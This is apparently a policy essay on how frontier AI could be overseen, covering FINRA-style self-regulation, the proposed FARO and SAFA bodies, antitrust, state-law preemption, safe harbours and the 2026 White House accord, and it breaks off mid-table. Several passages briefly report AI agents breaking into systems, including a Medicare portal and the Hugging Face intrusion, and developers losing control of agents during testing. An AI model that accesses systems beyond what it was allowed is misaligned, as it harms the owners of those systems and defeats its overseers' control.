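There is little evidence on how well FINRA enforces its rules, and most of it is unfavorable. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that SLCG Economic Consulting found FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG used customer complaints, regulatory records and links to expelled firms to identify at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have been labeled. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it may be inclined to see lax enforcement, and it had only public information. Even so, if it was right about just a few of the 13, FINRA was too lenient.

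Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. If compliance costs a firm $20 million a year and FINRA has a one-in-four chance of catching a firm that skips it, the fine must exceed $80 million to make compliance cheaper. A frontier developer could save far more than $20 million by skimping on safety, so an AI body would need much larger fines or the power to expel members.

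Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. None of these criticisms compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, which might be just as lenient. But the SEC was supervising FINRA all along, so government supervision evidently does not guarantee tough enforcement.

### FARO's board and budget

Google modelled FARO on bodies like these. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member, the industry would fund the organisation, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy could supervise it. FARO's staff could hold security clearances, and national security agencies would keep their own early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Google also cites the American Medical Association as a precedent, but this is a poor comparison because doctors don't have to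 join it.

Google doesn't specify whether independent directors or industry representatives would have the majority on the board, but Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most members to be independent. He suggested winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

The size of the majority matters too. If FINRA's governors voted in blocs, one public governor siding with the industry would tie the vote 11 to 11, and two would give the industry a majority. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities.

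Thomas proposes several protections against capture. The members would jointly elect the industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He thinks a good governor would resemble an activist investor more than an eminent academic, because the job calls for judgement and a willingness to challenge people.

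Under his plan, a candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. That should produce people the companies respect, but it would also let the industry reject anyone it feared, even though the independents are supposed to stand up to it. It would be safer to let the independents choose their own successors from a public list, with the supervising agency able to veto a candidate who had a conflict of interest.

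Industry funding also raises the risk of capture. Nguyen and colleagues compare such funding to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid for their own ratings. They propose using only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe, and letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the testing. Each company would commit money and access to its models together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

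Thomas would instead put a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If those customers spent $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $200 million. That would pay for 100 engineers at roughly $1 million a year each, Thomas's benchmark for good AI engineers, and leave $100 million for everything else. No developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fee. But Google both builds models and supplies computing power, so it would still be one of the largest contributors.

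A board may do too little even if companies don't control it. Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation left to itself to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. This would give companies a reason to keep writing rules, because most would rather do it themselves than leave it to an agency.

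Some conservatives object to this kind of organisation on principle. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state", meaning that opaque private groups were exercising the government's powers. The newer article replies that AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. Speed is a good reason to let a private body draft rules, but it doesn't justify secrecy. A law could require the body to publish its votes and disciplinary decisions.

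### How SAFA lost its government supervisor

The White House had wavered over AI oversight before Hassabis published his plan. In May, it shelved an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful models without a licensing regime. Unnamed sources told Semafor that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to shelve the order, and one source said that OpenAI had supported it. On 2 June, Trump signed the order on voluntary early access. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) considered it his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

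Hassabis spent months briefing the administration, the heads of rival companies and European officials before he published his essay in July. He told Axios that the administration's response sounded "very positive" and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reported that even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

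A few days later, Bloomberg described the plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026). According to its unnamed sources, the new regulator would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks, would help AI companies set the safety standards. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run.

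The White House drafted an executive order for a body that government and industry would run together, but the order stalled. Two summaries of The Information's reporting give different reasons. 李 attributes the delay to opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support within the administration. Both could be true, since the executives' objections may have led officials not to support the draft.

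It is less clear what Zuckerberg or Huang told the president. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. But The News International reports that in their August call he asked only for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. In mid-September The Straits Times quoted Huang calling predictions of AI catastrophe "irresponsible", but those remarks were not about a regulator. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use, so it would probably lose sales if oversight slowed those developers down.

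After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved, according to 李. The three companies were already talking. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that their discussions began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

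The companies therefore seem to have settled for a body without government supervision after failing to get the supervised one they wanted. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, so even the supervised body would have been a compromise for it. Still, setting up a private body before Congress acts could help the founders avoid a stricter one, whatever their first choice was.

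### What SAFA would do

OpenAI has confirmed the project, but the details of SAFA come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and the founders may have changed them since September.

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* reports that SAFA's safety standards would be voluntary.

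Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to add its own tests to those CAISI already runs, but the group had not agreed how the two bodies would divide the work. If both tested the same model and disagreed, the developer could publicise whichever result it preferred. The two bodies could prevent this by publishing their results together.

Membership and enforcement were also unsettled. SAFA could probably withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but its power over a developer would depend on what the developer agreed to when it joined.

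李 also lists people the working group had considered as leaders, though it had not yet approached all of them. The candidates for chief executive, chair and similar posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The founders were apparently looking for someone both parties would take seriously.

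The possible scientific advisers have the technical knowledge SAFA would need, but also conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which evaluates frontier models and might want SAFA's accreditation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Few people understand frontier testing well, so SAFA could hardly exclude everyone with such ties. It could keep Barnes out of decisions about accrediting evaluators and Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI.

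Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a similar group to SAFA, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on safety and industry standards. A person who had been involved with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions when the public worries about risks. SAFA would have to do something the Forum does not, such as failing a member's model and publishing the result.

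By early December SAFA's place was uncertain because the main bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. If one passed, SAFA would need a new role under that regulator or might have little left to do.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so the founders of a safety body have to be careful about what they agree on. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen carries little legal risk, because each company can still release whatever it likes. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release a new model before March, their customers would lose months of competition and could sue.

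The companies could not count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A joint pause on AI releases might fare better, since it would not fix prices and could be short, but a company's lawyers would still have good reason to worry.

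Writing standards can also break the law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had packed a standards group's meeting with recruits who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that one of the makers, Allied Tube, was not immune from antitrust liability. If SAFA's founders wrote standards that no open-weight model could meet, and banks then stopped buying such models, their developers could cite this case. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the leading developers a "cartel", an accusation that might reach a court.

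Thomas argues that Congress should exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust liability. The group would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could require their AI suppliers to follow them. Both solutions need the government's involvement, but SAFA's founders had planned to proceed without it.

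SAFA could reduce the risk by publishing its standards, giving outsiders a vote on them and leaving release decisions to each company. But it could not then coordinate a slowdown, a power Hassabis wanted his body to have. Companies that support oversight to escape a race would gain little from such a body.

### Meta's independent directors

Meta's plan to have its independent directors approve release criteria and review each release avoids the antitrust problem because it involves no agreement with competitors. It is also consistent with the worry about centralised control that Zuckerberg described to Axios, because if every developer had its own board, no single body could decide what the whole industry released.

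The arrangement has other advantages. Directors can see anything in the company, including models that no outsider knows about. If they can refuse a release, they have more power over Meta's models than CAISI would have under OpenAI's blueprint. Meta can also start without waiting for Congress.

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The directors also have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, whereas most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to the company. They might block a model that could ruin Meta and still approve one whose main risks fell on other people. Meta could make the directors' independence more credible by publishing its criteria for approving models and each decision, and by promising not to remove a director during a fixed term.

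Even an excellent internal board at Meta would have no authority over its rivals. If the board delayed a model for two months, another developer could take Meta's customers. An internal board would work better alongside an outside overseer, which could require every frontier developer to have such a board.

### Politics and pay in a government agency

Amodei prefers something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A government agency can bind companies that never agreed to join, and voters can remove the politicians who run it. It could also use the government's existing systems for protecting classified information, which would help because Nguyen and colleagues expect any body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's top targets for spies.

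The main objection to a government agency is that it is exposed to politics, as CAISI's leadership troubles in 2026 show. The administration replaced its first choice for director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months without giving a reason. Kahn reported that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in the administration's infighting over AI policy. An agency will struggle to develop consistent standards if it cannot keep a director for a year.

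Congress used to protect some agencies by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. Thomas writes that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will. He concludes that a private board now offers better protection, because the president cannot fire its members.

A private board would only partly shield safety standards from political pressure, because under Thomas's plan the supervising agency would have to approve every new rule and the annual budget. A president who disliked a new standard could have the agency reject it. The agency could also demand a rule on the subject and, if it judged the board's response inadequate, impose its own, which might be weaker. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons and would let courts review disputes, but an AI standard could be out of date before a court case ended.

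ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) offers another protection, a rule that would bar a government regulator from ever lowering its standards. A new administration then could not quietly weaken them. But if the regulator required a test that later proved useless, companies might have to keep running it for years. Congress could instead let the regulator relax a standard only after publishing evidence that the change would not increase risk.

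The other common objection concerns expertise. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants be paid the $1 million a year that good AI engineers can earn. Congress could exempt an agency from the usual pay rules and fund it through a levy on the industry, but he notes that it has never given a direct regulator all the freedoms that self-regulatory organisations have.

Pay is probably less of an obstacle than he suggests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employed more than 100 of the few hundred people Brundage and colleagues counted as working in outside safety evaluation. Some experts evidently accept less money for interesting work and access to unreleased models. An agency could also borrow specialists from universities, but it would have more trouble keeping them if its director changed every few months.

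A supervised self-regulatory organisation would still require expertise in government, since its supervisor has to understand the rules it approves. The SEC knows how to supervise such organisations but lacks the technical skill and secure facilities to judge a model's biological or cyber risks. Thomas prefers to build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff. The staff would stay in the Commerce Department but be separate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate.

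### Australia's plan and the problem of legitimacy abroad

An American body may not satisfy other governments, whoever runs it. Australia's government proposed its own AI safety regulator in November 2026, after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the agent was OpenAI's and that the government did not learn of the June breach until September.

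SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules might have shortened that delay, but only if they required a developer to tell the victim as well as SAFA. An Australian regulator could demand the information under Australian law, but it would need the developer's cooperation to inspect a model in California. It might make inspection a condition of selling to Australian customers.

Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and would reserve seats for those governments. Thomas would make foreign companies follow the rules without a vote, as they already do when they list shares on American exchanges. Under his plan, a Canadian company such as Cohere that built a frontier model for the American market would have no say in the rules, which is close to Gomez's complaint.

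Kahn suggests that an American body's rules could still spread to other countries if they were strict enough, much as many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. However, the FDA is a government agency, and the companies it regulates don't sit on its board.

### Dividing the jobs

Several organisations could share the work. A government agency could decide which developers are covered and issue emergency orders, since these powers affect companies that have not agreed to them. A supervised private body could draft technical standards and run tests, because speed and high salaries help most with those tasks. The agency would approve the standards and could write its own if the private body stalled. Each developer's directors would be responsible for what happened inside the company.

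SAFA could become the private body in such a system, as NERC did for electricity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn that Hassabis's plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. Congress could provide one by requiring every frontier developer to join by a set date.

SAFA should not be adopted as it stands. Thomas expects developers that join a voluntary body early to gain an advantage, because the norms they set are likely to last. That would encourage companies to join, but it would also let the founders write rules for competitors who had no vote. Before membership becomes compulsory, a new board with an independent majority should review every standard SAFA has written, and developers who were left out should have a chance to object.

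## State laws and liability as terms of the bargain

A company may accept a national oversight body in return for relief from state laws, protection in court, or both. Relief from state laws may take away states' power to write stricter rules, and protection in court may make injured people less likely to get compensation.

### Narrow and broad preemption

A few words in a federal statute can decide how many state laws it preempts, or overrides. Suppose a state requires sellers of AI hiring software to have an auditor check each year whether the software rejects qualified applicants because of their age. Congress then creates a national body that tests whether frontier models can help with weapons and cyberattacks.

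The hiring audit requirement stays in force if the federal law overrides only state rules on testing frontier models for catastrophic risk. If the law overrides every state law "relating to" AI models, the requirement ends and nothing replaces it, because the national body doesn't examine hiring.

Other wordings fall between these two. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its text. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do.

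| The federal law overrides state laws that | What a court would probably ask | The hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| Require catastrophic-risk tests of frontier models | Does the state require the same kind of test? | Survives |
| "Expressly" regulate AI development | Does the law's text name AI development and regulate it? | Survives |
| "Specifically" regulate AI development | Does the law in effect control how developers build models? | May fall if sellers can pass only by retraining the model |
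| "Relate to" AI models | Does the law mention AI models or have a connection with them? | Falls |

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws on chatbots and children. He worries more that it would prevent laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models become more dangerous.

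### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ask for

Under its "reverse federalism" approach, OpenAI asks Congress in its June blueprint to build on the requirements that California, New York and Illinois share, add a formal role for CAISI, and then override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep control of matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. They would lose any stricter rules on frontier safety, but the hiring audit would probably survive.

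This national rule would start from modest requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI calls the state laws a foundation, not an endpoint, but after preemption only Congress could build on them.

Lehane argues that a patchwork of state laws would take money away from safety work, especially at small companies. The cost of duplication is minor for a large developer, since even 50 separate state audits at $1 million each would cost a company with $30 billion in revenue less than 0.2% of that revenue. A bigger risk for a large developer is that one big state goes much further than the others, because the developer could hardly train a separate model for California. Preemption removes that risk in a way that matching state laws don't.

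Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. OpenAI's blueprint would not qualify, because it gives the government no power to block a release. Even a federal law that qualified would override state rules only on the tasks Congress had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. Courts would resolve doubts in the states' favour, and people could still sue under state law. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October does not fit these conditions well, because it would have limited the states' powers over dangerous models without including the strong federal powers in the June framework.

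Google writes that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security, and notes that it has supported some state laws. Its proposal for frontier models doesn't specify which state laws federal law would override. A lead jurisdiction could set minimum rules that states could add to, or it could stop states from regulating, and a company could support the first while lobbying for the second.

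### What the failed attempts at preemption showed

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have suspended state laws aimed at AI and, in Bullock's words, replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). President Trump then issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. But Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress, even with all three branches of government involved.

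The Great American AI Act attempted such a compromise. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months before the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted Trahan to agree. In return for the three-year freeze on state laws, the bill would have provided licensed auditors, federal minimum quality standards for companies' safety documents, and $100 million a year for CAISI.

Those federal powers would be useful because states may struggle to fill the gaps in their own laws. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit power to write them. Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good, because it would override so much state law.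 He would accept a deal in which states gave up only their laws on catastrophic risk in return for strong federal versions of the same duties.

By December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. An earlier proposal had offered companies relief from state laws without regulating them, but these bills would regulate them and provide little relief. The summer's incidents probably contributed to the change, as did the breadth of the earlier attempts, which threatened child safety laws with strong support in both parties. The companies might also get neither a national regulator nor relief from the states. In September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

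### How a safe harbour changes a company's choices

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal liability if it meets a stated standard. The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, proposed a broad one for AI. The state attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

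Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. A $30 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%, and the average harm from $100 million to $50 million. If victims have an 80% chance of winning in court, the developer expects to pay them $80 million without the precaution and $40 million with it. It takes the precaution, because $30 million plus $40 million is less than $80 million.

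Now suppose the developer can get a certificate that doesn't require the precaution. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice under three kinds of protection. The percentages are invented, and the costs leave out the certifier's fee.

| Effect of the certificate in court | Victims' chance of winning | Takes the precaution? | Developer's expected cost | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
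| No certificate | 80% | Yes | $70 million | None |
| Evidence of care | 70% | Yes | $65 million | $5 million |
| Presumption of care | 40% | No | $40 million | $30 million |
| Complete defence | 0% | No | $0 | $70 million |

The protection that attracts the most companies also does the most to discourage care beyond what the certifier requires. But if the certifier requires the precaution, a certificate that creates a presumption of care would leave the developer with an expected cost of $50 million, still $20 million less than without one, so the developer would both join and take the precaution. A safe harbour can therefore make the public safer if the certifier's standard requires at least as much care as fear of lawsuits would produce, and continues to do so as models change.

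For catastrophes too large for the company to pay for, a safe harbour would remove less of its incentive to be careful, and a demanding standard would matter more.

### The arguments over SB 813

Supporters of California's SB 813 doubted that ordinary agencies could keep up with AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a group of academics and civil society experts wrote that independent specialists could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. The bill would have given companies a reason to submit to those specialists without requiring them to. Its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

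The committee's staff described a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer. The staff also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers, as the auditors in Gujarat had.

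The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies didn't need the protection. A defendant can already tell a court that it followed a respected standard, which will help if the standard is good, so the new defence would matter most when the standard was poor. This is the best argument against a complete defence, but it doesn't account for the value of certainty to companies and their insurers, who can't know in advance what a jury will think of a standard.

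The main business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill even though it offered near-total immunity. The Chamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which victims could overcome with evidence. By January 2026, the bill's listed provisions included no legal protection, and TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

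The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed in September does not require companies to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed a standards commission from the bill on 24 August, though Gizmodo reported that the law creates one.

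The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, feared that this clause would turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". Companies might buy audits in case a jury held the lack of one against them. OpenAI endorsed the bill two weeks after the group's letter. The pressure to buy audits may benefit the public, since it gives companies a reason to be audited without taking away a victim's claim. But auditors can still accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result, so a lenient auditor could expect repeat business.

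OpenAI had supported much stronger protection in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company backed SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection covered harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons made with AI, but not harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

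Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Its June framework also rules out immunity, safe harbours and even a presumption against liability for companies that comply with federal rules. OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month, rejects "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI may have changed its mind after April, or it may not consider conditional protection from liability a blanket safe harbor.

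### The lawsuits that make protection more valuable

Legal protection became more attractive during 2026 as both Republican and Democratic states began pursuing OpenAI. In June, Florida sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

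After the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A class action filed in San Francisco alleges that the intrusion broke California's computer fraud law and that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own.

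California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

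The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. An order to change its practices could leave a state court overseeing how OpenAI tests its models, which might make a national body more attractive to the company.

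However, neither the Great American AI Act nor the first version of SB 813 would clearly have stopped this case. Bonta is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and the Act exempts generally applicable laws. That version of SB 813 covered claims for personal injury and property damage, not penalties for misleading the public. A company that wanted protection from suits like California's would have to ask for far more than either bill offered.

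In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors of similar risks, including "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbot, Duball reported. It also says that it is unclear which laws apply and that more autonomous models could cause more harm in the real world. These warnings show that a safe harbour would be worth something to Anthropic, which makes its public rejection of that protection more credible. Anthropic may not expect large losses, since companies list many risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over those left out.

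### Terms that would protect the public

The safest bargain would replace any state duty it removes with a federal duty of the same kind. States could give up their catastrophic-risk audits of frontier models in return for federal audits at least as strict, but keep their laws on hiring, privacy and children. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes something similar. The federal government would have exclusive control over biological and cybersecurity risks, while state consumer protection and tort law, which lets people sue for harm, would stay in place. Congress would have to define that boundary carefully, because when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the break-in is both a cybersecurity matter and grounds for a lawsuit.

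State duties should end only when the federal body has begun the same work. If a three-year freeze started the day the law passed, and the body needed two years to license its auditors, the public would go three years without state audits and get only one year of federal ones. State powers should also return if the body loses its funding or stops doing audits. An expiry date would give companies less certainty, but it would make Congress revisit the bargain, so the country would not be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026.

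Courts should treat compliance only as evidence of care. If Congress has to offer a presumption of care to get companies to cooperate, it should do so only where the government approves the standard and someone other than the developer chooses the certifier. A developer that hid an incident or ignored a danger it knew about should lose the presumption. State attorneys general should be able to enforce the federal standard in case a president prefers not to.

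A developer would then answer to one body, on one timetable, for tests of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. The state would still audit the hiring software, and another company could still sue if the model broke into its servers.

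## How the need for consent limits what a voluntary body can demand

Unless Congress passes a law, the United States will have to rely on oversight that companies can decline. A voluntary body loses members as it asks more of them, so if it wants every developer to join, it can ask only for what the least willing one will accept.

### Strictness against membership

Suppose six frontier developers pose the same risk, and each would join a voluntary body only if its rules were no stricter than a certain level. Level 1 might mean publishing a safety framework, and level 9 might mean letting outsiders block a release. The strictest levels the six would accept are 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying the body's strictness by its number of members gives a rough measure of what it achieves.

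| Strictness | Members | Strictness × members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much strictness a real developer would tolerate. In this example, a strict body of three achieves more than three times as much as a lax body of six. Any strictness level from 4 to 7 attracts the same three members, so a body that goes above 3 can go to 7 without losing any more members.

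The result depends on that gap. If the six developers' limits were 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the best body would have five members at level 5 and score 25. A small club like SAFA, which has three founders, therefore makes the most sense if the rest of the industry would accept very little.

The scores also leave out what non-members do. As in the race game, they can release models sooner and take the members' customers, which undoes part of the strict three-member body's gain. If that body loses more than about 43% of its gain this way, its score drops from 21 to below 12, which is less than the four-member body scores at level 3 if it loses nothing. The four-member body would probably lose something too, because two developers are still outside it. If it lost 20%, the strict body would still score higher unless it lost more than 54% of its own gain.

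The reluctant developers may also be more dangerous. If each posed more than 3.75 times as much risk as a willing developer, a five-member body at level 2 would achieve more than the strict three-member body.

Finally, members might not do what they promised. If the three strict members did only half of what they promised, their score would fall to 10.5, less than four members would achieve by fully complying at level 3.

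### What the White House accord asks for

The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is closer to the broad, lax kind of body. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its text. Each company that signed it on 29 September 2026 agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".
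2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third layer amounts to a procedural audit, because the company designs the controls that the auditor checks. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation. But her question is a good one, because the third layer sets no qualifications for the auditor.

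The accord's terms may be mild because Zuckerberg apparently wrote them. An accord for the whole industry has to suit its least willing member, and he was one of the least willing. He had opposed any review that delayed a release, and the accord contains none. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he started thinking about the accord at a White House state dinner a week before the signing, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted it.

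Even so, Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, Stan reported. The strictness of the pact probably doesn't fully explain their decisions. Microsoft later signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). A company may also stay out of a pact because of who sponsors it or how quickly it has to decide.

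The accord doesn't prevent companies from doing more, such as giving outside evaluators the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. A company can make its own promises as strict as it likes, because no other company has to agree to them.

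### What the signatories have done since

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It set up a working group on the accord and began planning a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents.

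The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to the timetable below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the timetable from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
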